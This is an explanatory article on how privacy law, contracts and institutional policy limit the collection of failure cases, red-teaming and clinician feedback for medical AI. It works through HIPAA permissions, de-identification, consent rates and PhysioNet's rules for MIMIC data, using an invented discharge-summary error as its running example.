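# Privacy law as a constraint on red-teaming and human feedback in medical AI

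## What medical AI testing needs, and which privacy rules apply

Medical AI systems draft clinical notes, answer patients' questions and check prescriptions. Most of the recent ones use large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write responses to what users type. To find and correct these systems' mistakes, a developer or hospital needs to know what the patient's record contained, what the system wrote and what a competent clinician would have written instead. Most of this is private patient information, and privacy law in the United States and Europe limits who may see it, how long they may keep it and what they may do with it. Using it to test or improve software counts as secondary use, meaning a use other than the care for which it was collected.

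### How developers test and correct a medical model

The simplest way to test a medical AI is to give it cases and score its answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, divides a test case into the context that the model must read, a prompt, a reference response, and a metric for scoring the model's answer against the reference. In one example, the context is a note about a 70-year-old man with uncontrolled blood pressure, unstable clotting results and an earlier major bleed. The prompt asks for his HAS-BLED score, an estimate of bleeding risk, and the reference response is 4. If the sentence about the earlier bleed were deleted, the correct score would be 3.

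Few published tests use real patient records. Stanford HAI cites a review in the medical journal JAMA that put the share at 5%. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of a single specialty, found that 45 of 187 studies (24.1%) used them, while another 48 described their data too vaguely to classify. Privacy is only partly why. Exam questions are also public, come with answers and are easy to mark, and researchers complain in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that the field relies on them too heavily.

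*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) did use real records, sampled from the health data of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, each sampled patient's coded history of diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and hospital stays in date order. The model had to decide whether the patient's medicines needed changing, and how. An experienced clinician graded its output for 277 patients. The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem, but its full answer was correct for only 46.9% of the 277. The clinician saw the model's output while grading, which probably raised its score. Stronger models have come out since, so the breakdown of the errors is more useful than the percentage.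 Of 178 failures, 25 were errors of fact about drugs or guidelines. The other 153 (86%) came from misjudging the patient's situation or the way care works in practice.

Two of these failures involved kidney function. A 68-year-old man was taking the anticoagulant apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, and his creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, was 135 µmol/L. The model advised a lower dose, which was wrong because the guideline also requires the patient to be over 80 or to weigh under 60 kg. A reviewer needs the patient's creatinine, age and weight to judge that advice. The other patient had diabetes, advanced kidney disease and poorly controlled blood sugar, and the model advised stopping the diabetes drug metformin without suggesting a replacement. This advice looks sound to a reviewer who has only the kidney result, who would need the blood sugar result to see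 that it is harmful.

A failure case is a record like this, with the input, the harmful or wrong output, and the context that shows why it was wrong. Normand and colleagues published 45 of them as short vignettes. The context that explains the error, such as an age, a set of diagnoses or an odd combination of drugs, might also let someone recognise the patient. Identifying omissions depends on the record even more than identifying errors does, because nobody can count an omission without knowing what information the model was given. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scores models against criteria specific to each patient and counts omissions separately from errors.

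Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, to find its faults before users do. Testers can invent the prompts, but good ones often start from something that went wrong with a real patient. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals put 376 prompts to several versions of ChatGPT, and 20.1% of the responses were inappropriate. Of the prompts that the older GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, 21.5% got inappropriate responses from later versions. Teams therefore have reason to keep their test cases and rerun them on each new model, but privacy rules and contracts restrict record-keeping.

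Human feedback is people's ratings, corrections or written criteria, which developers use to train a model or to score it. (A list of weighted criteria is a rubric.) A clinician's correction can serve directly as a training example. Ratings usually pass through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. In the common version a rater reads a prompt *x* and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model assigns each answer a number *r*, and the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is

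P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers with a high *r*. The prompt *x* appears in both terms. If the prompt leaves out the patient's kidney function, a rater may well prefer the answer with the wrong dose, and the reward model will then give higher scores to the same mistake in other patients' cases.

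Clinicians' feedback can also provide answer keys for testing models. Normand and colleagues turned their clinician's grades into a reference list of problems and remedies, then used another language model to grade six model configurations against it, with ten runs each. The team did all of this inside a secure research environment, using models it could install there. Its access ended on November 8, 2025, so testing a newer model on the same patients would require a new approval. Similarly, the Stanford team chose its six models from those available inside the hospital's secure systems because it could not send patient data to public online services.

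### How many cases a rare failure takes

Suppose a model makes a certain dangerous error at a rate *p* per encounter, an encounter being one consultation or other contact with a patient. If encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no such error in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that quantity must fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

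By the rule of three, an error that occurs once in 2,000 encounters takes about 6,000 encounters to catch at least once with 95% confidence. Developers can seldom tell what went wrong from one example, and a 95% chance of collecting at least ten takes about 31,400 encounters. These figures assume that reviewers notice every error, and they double if reviewers notice only half.

Drug safety researchers use the rule in the other direction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if no harmful events are seen in *n* patients, the rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. The clinician in the NHS study judged none of the model's failures likely to cause a death. The study had 277 patients, so the rate of such failures could still be as high as 1 in 92. That limit applies to patients like those in the sample, which the researchers had weighted towards complicated cases.

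Suppose a hospital asks patients for permission and only a tenth agree. Six thousand encounters then yield 600 usable ones, and the chance of catching the 1-in-2,000 error drops from 95% to 26%. The hospital would need 60,000 encounters to get back to 95%. If the 600 contain no errors, it can rule out only error rates above 1 in 200.

A tenth is a pessimistic assumption, but low consent rates do occur. *REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Geneva hospital wrote to 44,819 former inpatients asking to use their data in research, and 23% signed. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies in which patients had to agree actively (opt-in) and found an average consent rate of 84%. One study in that review tried both procedures on parents whose children's vaccination and hospital records researchers wanted to link.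 The consent rate was 21% with opt-in and 95.6% with opt-out, where silence counts as agreement. These differences suggest that the way a hospital asks greatly affects how many people agree.

| Share of patients whose records are usable | Encounters needed for 6,000 usable cases | Chance of catching a 1-in-2,000 error in 6,000 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6,000 | 95% |
| 95.6% (opt-out, single study) | about 6,300 | 94% |
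| 84% (opt-in, pooled average) | about 7,100 | 92% |
| 23% (opt-in by post, Geneva) | about 26,000 | 50% |
| 10% (assumed) | 60,000 | 26% |

The arithmetic also holds only if people who consent resemble those who do not, and in Geneva they differed. Excluding those who actively refused, 39.7% of patients with cancer signed, compared with 19.6% of patients with dementia. The patients whose treatment the model in the NHS study misjudged included people with dementia or advanced frailty. For instance, it recommended preventive drugs to patients near the end of life. Records collected by consent would underrepresent these patients, and collecting more records the same way would not correct this.

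Whether a tester needs consent from each patient depends on which law applies. Normand and colleagues did not have to ask for it because they used pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces the patient's identity, under an approval from the regional health data programme.

### Four families of law

The main health privacy law in the United States is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), together with its privacy and security rules. It applies to health plans, claims clearinghouses, and health providers that bill electronically, which it calls covered entities. Identifiable health information that they hold is protected health information, or PHI. A software company is usually not a covered entity. However, *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in a New York bar association journal, uses the example of an AI scribe to explain that a developer becomes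 a business associate when it receives PHI to do work for a provider. The developer must then sign a written agreement and follow the "minimum necessary" standard, which limits each use or disclosure to the information its purpose requires. HIPAA does not cover de-identified data, which are records altered so that they no longer count as being about an identifiable person. It also permits some internal quality work on PHI without the patient's authorization.

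Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital, a university and an app company each need a legal ground for handling the same patient's record. The GDPR places health data in a special category that organisations may not process unless an exception applies. As de Man and colleagues summarise it, organisations need both a lawful basis under Article 6 and a further condition under Article 9. Consent is the usual starting point. Member states have implemented the GDPR's research exemption differently, so a study that can go ahead without consent in one country may need it in another. Pseudonymised records generally remain personal data for anyone able to reverse the code. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

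Consumer protection and state law cover much of what HIPAA leaves out, especially health apps and chatbots that people use on their own. Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* describes how US policy now backs patients who want to move their records "between systems and protection frameworks", as a patient does by downloading a hospital record and uploading it to a chatbot. The data is then less consistently protected than in a hospital, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and some states have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires consent for collecting health data beyond what a service needs to work. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA*, a privacy group's digest of a press article, quotes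 the overstated view that only the company's terms of service govern the data after such a move.

People who test AI in lending or fraud detection face a comparable problem with financial privacy law. The main US statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, binds financial institutions much as HIPAA binds health providers. A bank must generally give customers notice and a chance to opt out before it shares their personal financial information with an unaffiliated company, with exceptions, including for service providers. A separate rule forbids banks to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, and customers cannot waive it.

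### Statute, contract, company policy and caution

HIPAA or the GDPR sometimes prevents a tester from obtaining a failure case, but often the obstacle is something else, such as a contract between two companies. People tend to blame the privacy laws in both situations, although the remedies differ. The companies can renegotiate their contract in a week, while only a legislature can amend a statute.

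Statutes and the regulations that agencies issue under them set limits that the parties cannot waive by agreement. A hospital may not give a developer identifiable records for every purpose that would be useful.

Contracts often restrict the use of patient data more than the law does. HIPAA requires a business associate agreement, but the hospital and developer negotiate many of its terms, and the hospital can forbid de-identifying records for the developer's own use even where the law would allow it. Another common term is zero data retention, which means the AI provider stores neither the customer's inputs nor the model's outputs. If the model then gives a dangerous answer, the provider has no record of it to examine, and the case is lost unless the hospital kept a copy.

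According to *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Anthropic has stated that it does not train its models on users' health data. This is the company's own policy, which HIPAA does not require of a consumer service. The policy protects users, but it also prevents their conversations from being used as training feedback.

Institutional caution is when hospitals, ethics boards and their lawyers decline to do what the law allows. US regulations let a research ethics board waive written consent when a study carries minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, about a study of prostate cancer records, notes that some boards still refuse the waiver when a study enrols patients as it goes along. Lawsuits give institutions a reason to be cautious. In November 2026,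 MedCity News' *Artificial Intelligence Coverage* reported several over patient consent and the sharing of recorded conversations with outside entities.

ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that a US healthcare organisation blocked access to an AI tool for clinical decisions after finding that a doctor had entered details from the records of over 100 patients. HIPAA probably prohibited those entries if the information identified patients and the organisation had no business associate agreement with the vendor, but they may have been lawful if it had one. In either case, the organisation itself chose to block the tool, which stopped its clinicians from finding further errors through use.

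## One wrong discharge summary under US health privacy law

HIPAA's rules on using and disclosing patient information do not mention AI. Under them, whether a hospital or developer may use a failure case depends on who wants it and for what purpose. An invented example shows how much the answer varies.

A 91-year-old man with a mechanical heart valve takes warfarin, a blood thinner, to keep clots from forming on the valve. On March 3 he is on a ferry that hits a pier, an accident that makes the local news, and he arrives at hospital with heavy bleeding in his thigh. The doctors stop the warfarin. On March 7 a cardiologist types a note saying that the bleeding from the ferry accident has settled and the patient should restart warfarin on March 9. He goes home on March 8. The hospital's AI drafts a discharge summary from the list of current medicines, and the draft omits warfarin because it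 is on hold that day. A doctor notices, adds the drug and the restart date, and signs the summary. If nobody had noticed, the man might have stayed off warfarin and had a stroke.

The failure case consists of the notes and medicines list, the AI's draft, and the doctor's correction, which is also human feedback. All of it is protected health information (PHI). Hospitals and their contractors may not use or disclose PHI unless regulations written by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) permit or require it (§ 164.502 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations). HHS's latest rewrite of these regulations takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026).

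### The hospital studies the error and the vendor fixes it

The hospital can send the corrected summary to the man's family doctor as part of his treatment. When its quality team opens the same record to find out why the AI left out the warfarin, the purpose becomes health care operations. The eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* includes "quality assessment and improvement activities" in that term, and the hospital doesn't need the patient's authorization for these. The team may count how often drafts omit drugs that are on hold. It may also rerun the AI on the man's record with a different drug or a later restart date to see when the error recurs. This is red-teaming on a real patient's record, and HIPAA permits it if the hospital is trying to improve its own care.

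Under the same definition, the permission applies only if "the obtaining of generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose". The team's results might look interesting enough for a journal article on how language models handle paused medicines. One commenter on the original rule worried about this "crossover" from operations into research, according to the HHS commentary reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. Because the test is the primary purpose, a hospital that set out to fix its own system does not break the rule by learning something others could use. If it designed the study to benefit other hospitals, it needs one of the permissions for research. Many projects have both aims, and a cautious hospital may send all of them to its ethics board.

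The law protects psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps apart from the rest of the record, more strictly. A hospital needs the patient's authorization for nearly every use of them, including most quality work. If an AI system summarises these notes badly, the hospital cannot study the failure as freely as it can study the missing warfarin.

The quality team must also follow the minimum necessary standard, which does not apply when a hospital sends records to another provider for treatment. Under the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a hospital may use an entire medical record only when it has "specifically justified" needing all of it. This is easy to apply to a wrong dose, since a reviewer needs only a few fields to check one. A reviewer looking for a missing drug does not know in advance where the record mentions it, and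 in this case only the cardiologist's typed note does. The hospital can comply by writing down why its reviewers need every note from the admission, so the standard adds paperwork but does not forbid the review. (A bill in Congress would order HHS to write rules on how the standard applies to AI.)

If the hospital's staff can't repair the software, the vendor can do so as a business associate, provided its contract with the hospital covers the work. The hospital may rely on the vendor's statement that it is asking for no more PHI than it needs, if that reliance is reasonable. The vendor's engineers read the record, see that the system reads only current medicines, and change it to read the notes as well. If the product runs on another company's language model and that company receives PHI, that company becomes a subcontractor and must accept the same restrictions.

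### The vendor wants to improve its product for everyone

The vendor sells the same drafting system to other hospitals and would like to train it on the doctor's correction. The regulations give much less support for this use. A business associate may generally do with PHI only what the hospital itself could do, and training a product for other customers is hard to describe as part of this hospital's operations. The contract may make an exception for the vendor's own "proper management and administration" (eCFR, § 164.504).

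The regulations do not define that phrase. It appears next to a permission for carrying out the vendor's legal responsibilities, which suggests that it means running the company, including its accounts and audits. If it also covered product development, vendors could do a great deal with PHI that the hospital could not, and the general restriction would have little effect. A vendor can argue that maintaining its product is part of managing any software company, and some vendors will have contracts drafted on that broader reading, but the narrower one seems more convincing.

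The vendor can pass on part of what it learned without using the record again. "The system misses drugs whose restart date falls after discharge" describes software and doesn't identify anyone. Engineers who found the fault while working for one hospital can check for it in the versions they supply to others, and if all customers share one model, a single repair fixes it for all of them. The vendor still lacks permission to keep the man's record as a training example or test case for its own purposes.

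A hospital also may not sell PHI without the patient's authorization. A sale includes a disclosure for which the hospital "directly or indirectly receives remuneration" from the recipient. A discount on the software in exchange for training rights could count as remuneration. Exceptions include disclosures for research where the recipient pays only the cost of preparing and sending the data.

Even a vendor that uses the record only to serve the hospital may have to give it up later. The contract must require the vendor to return or destroy all PHI when the relationship ends, if feasible, and to keep no copies "in any form". The vendor would have to give up a test built from the man's record, although it would want to rerun that test on each new version of the system. The contract's effect on a model trained on the record is less clear. If someone could extract the cardiologist's note from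 the model, the hospital would have a good argument that the vendor still holds PHI.

### Pooling cases from several hospitals

If the AI omits a paused blood thinner from one summary in 2,000, a hospital that discharges 6,000 patients a year should expect only three cases a year. Ten such hospitals together should expect 30, enough to start looking for a pattern.

The hospitals cannot freely exchange their cases. A covered entity may disclose PHI for another covered entity's quality work only if both have, or had, a relationship with the patient and the information concerns that relationship. The hospital could therefore send the case to a rehabilitation clinic that treated the ferry passenger, but not to a hospital across the state that merely uses the same software.

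A shared vendor can pool the hospitals' data if each hospital's contract with the vendor allows it. HIPAA calls this data aggregation, in which a business associate combines PHI from several covered entities "to permit data analyses that relate to the health care operations" of those entities. HHS left the definition out of the proposed rule but added it to the final one, according to the data aggregation part of Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The vendor could then tell all ten hospitals how often their summaries omit paused drugs and which wards have the most omissions.

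Training is harder to fit into this permission, partly because HIPAA's text refers to "data analyses" and a trained model is more than an analysis. If the vendor trains a model on the pooled corrections and supplies it only to the ten hospitals, it can argue that the work relates to their operations. That argument weakens once the vendor sells the model to an eleventh hospital that contributed no corrections.

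### Research, with or without the patient's signature

The hospital can ask the patient for permission. If the man signs an authorization, the vendor may use his record for any purpose the form describes, including product training, and the minimum necessary standard no longer applies. The hospital may not make his treatment depend on signing. Asking permission works well for one striking failure but much less well for thousands of ordinary records, because many patients never answer such requests.

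Researchers who cannot ask everyone can apply for a waiver from an institutional review board (a research ethics board) or a privacy board. The criteria in § 164.512 are more specific than a general balancing of benefits and risks. The board must find that:

- the use involves no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver
- it could not practicably go ahead without the PHI

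To show minimal risk, the researchers need a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as the research allows, and written assurances that they will not reuse or disclose the PHI except for limited purposes. A study of last year's discharge summaries could meet these conditions. A permanent collection of failure cases for testing every future model is harder to reconcile with the promises about destruction and reuse. But the rule allows researchers to keep identifiers for a health or research reason, so a board could approve such a collection if the application explained why it was necessary.

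Researchers preparing a protocol may look through records without a waiver to learn whether enough cases exist, as long as no PHI leaves the hospital. They may also use dead patients' records without authorization or board approval if they state that they need them and will study only people who have died. Researchers could therefore obtain the ferry passenger's record more easily if he had died of a stroke. Studying errors that doctors catch in time requires more permission, though such errors are probably far more common.

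### A limited data set or de-identified data

The hospital can also share the case as a limited data set, which leaves out 16 kinds of direct identifier but is still PHI. The recipient must sign a data use agreement, promising among other things not to identify or contact the patients. It may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations. HIPAA requires neither patient authorization nor a waiver of it for this sharing.

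HIPAA does not cover de-identified data, so a vendor may use it to train a product for all customers. The hospital can de-identify the data itself or let the vendor do so under their contract. HIPAA recognises two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to relatives, employers and household members, and must not actually know that what remains could identify the patient. Under expert determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge decides that the risk of identification "is very small" and documents the analysis. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small". The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain, so they might approve a case for release to one vendor under tight controls but not for publication online.

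| Identifiers that Safe Harbor removes | What a limited data set may keep | Examples in the ferry passenger's record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Names | None | His name, and his daughter's if a note mentions her |
| 2. Places smaller than a state, except the first three zip code digits where that area has over 20,000 people | Town, city and full zip code | The ferry's home port |
| 3. Dates other than the year, and exact ages over 89 | Dates and exact ages | March 3, 7, 8 and 9; his age, which becomes "90 or older" |
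| 4–17. Telephone and fax numbers; email addresses; social security, medical record, health plan, account and certificate or licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; web and IP addresses; biometric identifiers; full-face photographs | None | His record number and the serial number of his heart valve |
| 18. Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code | Not on the list of removals | Possibly the ferry accident |

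The limited data set suits this failure case well because it can include the dates and the cardiologist's note. However, a vendor cannot use it unless its work qualifies as research or operations.

Safe Harbor does more damage because it requires removing the discharge date and the restart date, and the error arose from the restart date falling one day after discharge. An editor could replace them with "day 6" and "day 7", since the rule lists elements of dates and not intervals, and the case would still make sense. However, the note mentions the ferry accident in the same sentence as the instruction to restart. Software that searches for names and numbers may leave "ferry accident" in, and anyone who read the local news could then identify the patient.

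Some invented numbers show how quickly rare details and dates single a person out. If traits occur independently, the expected number of people who share all of them is the population multiplied by the frequency of each trait. Take a city of 500,000 in which 1 person in 1,000 is 91 years old, 1 in 500 has a mechanical valve, and 1 in 3,650 enters hospital after an accident on a given day:

500,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/500 × 1/3,650 ≈ 0.0003

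A record with all these details is almost certainly his. Safe Harbor widens the place to a state, say of 5 million people, the age to 90 or older (1 in 200), and the date to a year, in which 1 in 10 such people enters hospital after an accident:

5,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 5

About five people match the other details, but only one of them was on the ferry. An editor can delete the ferry accident by hand and still have a usable de-identified case, because the accident does not explain the AI's mistake. The heart valve has to stay because it shows why the omission was dangerous. In other failures, the rare detail explains the mistake. If the AI had confused two drugs for a disease with three known patients in the state, keeping the disease in the case would risk identifying the patient, but readers could not understand the mistake without it.

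Developers can learn the most from these unusual cases, since they probably have plenty of examples of common errors already, but the unusual cases also take the most work to de-identify. A hospital can have staff carefully edit 20 of them, but for 20,000 it will rely on software, which may either miss details like the ferry or delete so much text that nobody can see what went wrong.

### Reporting the error to a Patient Safety Organization

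The hospital may also report the omission to a Patient Safety Organization, one of the bodies that HHS lists under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 to collect and analyse error reports from health providers. HIPAA allows the hospital to send identifiable details under a written agreement, because the definition of business associate in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) includes contractors that handle PHI for patient safety activities.

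The report and the hospital's accompanying analysis become patient safety work product. Courts generally cannot order the hospital to hand them over, so staff can write frankly about what went wrong. They are also confidential, so the hospital and the organization may share them only for patient safety work between providers and under some other exceptions. An AI vendor does not automatically qualify, but the organization may be able to give it a version that identifies neither patients nor providers.

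The man's original medical record does not become confidential in this way just because a copy went into the safety report. A hospital that wants the vendor to fix the fault can send the original notes, the draft and the correction under its existing contract, and keep its own analysis for the safety report. It should decide this before the investigation begins, because if staff record everything they find only in the patient safety system, the hospital may struggle to share their findings with the people who maintain the software.

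### Dinerstein v. Google

The best-known lawsuit over hospital records and AI development concerned data that a hospital had described as de-identified. In 2017 the University of Chicago and Google began building models to predict readmissions and other medical events. According to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the university gave Google the records of every adult its hospital had treated from January 2010 through June 2016. One of these patients was Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015.

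Dinerstein sued both organisations in 2019. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so he brought claims under state law, including breach of contract, consumer fraud and intrusion upon seclusion. The law firm newsletter *Health Care Privacy Lawsuit Tees Up Next Standing Battleground in Privacy Cases* (2020) still described HIPAA's de-identification rules as a key part of the case. The records reportedly contained doctors' notes and treatment dates. Data with treatment dates cannot satisfy Safe Harbor, though a hospital may include the dates in a limited data set that it shares for research. Dinerstein also argued that the university had sold the records, because Google gave it a licence to use the resulting models.

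The district court dismissed the case in 2020, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds on July 11, 2023. It held that Dinerstein lacked standing because he had not alleged the kind of harm needed to sue in federal court. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) attributes the decision to the removal of identifying details from the data. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) lists the outcome as "affirmed as modified".

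*Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, called the decision a major win for privacy compliance officers. The decision does make similar lawsuits harder to bring when nobody has traced a record to a patient. But a ruling on standing does not establish that the transfer complied with HIPAA, and HHS can investigate a hospital whether or not a patient can sue. A hospital deciding whether to send dated notes to a vendor learns from the case that its risk of a successful class action is lower than it might have feared, but learns little about which permission to use.

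### Operations, research or product development

Lawyers disagree about how to classify AI development, and the classification determines which permissions are available. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in 2023 that it can count as research. HIPAA defines research as "a systematic investigation", including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A developer can show that its work is systematic by setting out a goal, a process and a way of measuring the result. The knowledge is generalizable, on this argument, if the developer intends to apply the AI to patients beyond those whose records it studied. Publication is not required. HHS's guidance on human research does not treat it as the deciding factor, and HHS has long treated commercial drug trials as research.

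The comparison with drug trials is weak in one respect. A trial helps the company sell the drug, but it also produces a finding about whether the drug works and how safe it is. A vendor that trains its system on a doctor's correction may improve its product without producing a finding that anyone could state. Measuring how often AI summaries omit paused drugs fits the definition of research better, so an ethics board could reasonably accept a testing project and reject a training project that used the same records.

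Classifying the work as operations is attractive because the hospital then needs neither authorization nor a waiver. The case for this classification is strong when a hospital adjusts a system for its own patients. It weakens as the vendor emphasises the benefit to everyone else, because operations exclude studies whose primary purpose is generalizable knowledge. A vendor therefore cannot comfortably describe the same work to the ethics board as producing general knowledge and to the hospital's lawyers as internal quality improvement.

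HIPAA has no category for product development. If a project is neither research nor operations, and no other permission covers it, the vendor needs authorization or de-identified data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, research also normally requires authorization or a waiver, and a business associate must check that its contracts with hospitals allow research use. Most do not unless the parties have negotiated it. For a vendor with an approved study, the remaining obstacle may be the contract, which the hospital can change.

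### What the health sector asked for and what EPIC wants

In a request for information, HHS (2025) asked the public how the department could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. Nearly 500 submissions arrived by the February 23, 2026, deadline, according to Sheppard Mullin's *HHS Asks the Public*. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that they came from health providers, researchers and professional groups, among others.

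HHS summarised the replies at an online event on June 25, published as *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). Arman Sharma, the department's deputy chief AI officer, said that people wanted better coordination between agencies, help putting AI into practice, and better evaluation and benchmarking. They wanted, in Sharma's words, "to begin to quantify what exactly good means when it comes to AI". Changes to HIPAA were not among the three needs. Sharma also said that AI depends on "data liquidity", and praised the department's work to make records available to patients and providers.

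Better benchmarks would need cases like the ferry passenger's. A discharge summary test built only from tidy records would not show how a system handles a drug that is on hold. A programme run by ARPA-H, HHS's research agency, may avoid part of the difficulty. It is funding an AI agent that could change heart failure patients' medication, and a separate system to help people supervise the agent. Hospitals will help develop the technology and then test it in randomised trials. Researchers can ask patients for authorization when they enrol in the trials, but that would not help a hospital that wants to learn from last year's mistakes.

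The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, had told HHS in February to put patient protections ahead of faster adoption. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) recommends that developers obtain separate and explicit consent before training AI even on a patient's de-identified data, rather than rely on the forms patients sign on admission. EPIC also wants rules limiting the PHI in any health AI system to the minimum necessary, a review of whether HIPAA's de-identification methods are adequate, and stronger security. It argues that large datasets can identify people when someone combines them, even after a hospital has followed the HIPAA standard. The ferry example gives this some support, because a single news story narrows five matching patients to one.

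EPIC's account of past incidents is less reliable than its general point. It cites the Chicago records as a case where patients' identities were exposed, but Dinerstein lost because he could not show such a harm. It also says that a Google project exposed chest X-rays that showed patients' jewellery, but the headline of the newspaper article it cites says that Google "almost" made them public.

The advocacy group EPIC's strongest example of a bad medical AI system also shows how strict consent rules could make such failures harder to detect. Epic, an unrelated medical records company, claimed 76% to 83% accuracy for a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. EPIC cites a later study of 27,000 patients that found an accuracy of about 63% and showed that the system missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Researchers could find those missed patients only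 by comparing the system's warnings with patients' actual outcomes. If they had needed each patient's signature, they would have had fewer records and perhaps a less representative group.

However, EPIC's consent proposal concerns training. The hospital could still use the ferry passenger's record without his consent to check its own system as part of health care operations. The vendor would need his explicit consent to train on the doctor's correction, even after removing his name, the dates and any mention of the ferry.

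## Hospital records as test data: MIMIC and MedHELM

Once a hospital has de-identified its records, HIPAA no longer restricts who may have them, but the hospital can still set conditions by contract. The best-known records shared under such conditions are in the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC). They come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and cover intensive care and, in later versions, other hospital care. PhysioNet, an online repository of medical research data, distributes them. Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025) states that most published results are based on either MIMIC or private data.

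### How researchers get access to MIMIC

MIMIC is free, but PhysioNet restricts who can download it. Applicants must explain what they want the data for, prove they have completed training in research ethics and HIPAA, and sign PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0*. They promise not to try to identify any patient or institution, not to share access with anyone else, and to use the data only for scientific research. If they find a detail that might identify someone, they must tell PhysioNet where it is. If they openly publish results, they must also publish the code that produced them. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

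Under these terms, a vendor may not train a commercial product on MIMIC unless it can honestly call the work scientific research. PhysioNet could relax them without a change in the law, but it has reasons not to, because the notes contain a great deal of clinical detail and the agreement reduces the chance that someone will try to match the notes to real people.

The agreement also limits what researchers can do with the errors they find. If a model summarises a MIMIC record and leaves out that a blood thinner was paused, the failure case contains restricted text. The researcher may describe the error in a paper but may not share the full case with a colleague who has no access to MIMIC.

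### PhysioNet's rules for language models

Many of the strongest language models run only on their providers' servers, so a researcher who wants to test one has to send it the records. PhysioNet has published two notices about this. In PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), it told researchers that the agreement forbids pasting records into ChatGPT or sending them through OpenAI's API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. It then suggested services they could use instead. One was Microsoft's Azure, which offers OpenAI's models, provided that the researcher opted out of human review. Without the opt-out, Microsoft's staff might read some of the text to check for abuse of the service, and PhysioNet pointed out that researchers have no right to permit this. (The notice is dated April 18, 2023, but it names Google's Gemini, which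 did not exist until that December, so PhysioNet must have edited it later.)

PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), dated September 24, is stricter.

| | Notice dated April 2023 | Notice of September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing data with third parties | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Suggested services | Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Gemini on Google's cloud, Anthropic's Claude | None |
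| Human review by the provider | Researchers must opt out on Azure | Researchers should verify that there is none |
| Storage by the provider | No rule | Zero data retention |
| Training on the data | Reassurance about particular services | Researchers should verify that there is none |
| Models on the researcher's own computers | No advice | Strongly recommended |

Both notices forbid sending the data through an API, but they also explain how researchers can do so. Presumably PhysioNet does not count a service as a third party receiving the data if the service stores nothing and nobody there can read it. In the 2025 notice, however, PhysioNet warns that a service promising zero retention may still log or cache what it receives, and that researchers should not use a service whose practices they cannot fully verify. Few academics can inspect a cloud company's logs, so cautious researchers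 will run a model locally.

### Why the provider does not learn of the error

Suppose a researcher sends 2,000 MIMIC discharge notes to a commercial model, asks which drugs each patient should take at home, and finds that 30 of the answers omit a blood thinner. If the researcher used a consumer service with ordinary settings, the provider might have stored those 30 exchanges and used them to train its next model, and its staff might have read some of them.

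Under PhysioNet's terms, the provider has no record of the 30 dangerous answers. The researcher has the only copies and may not forward them, because they contain the patients' notes.

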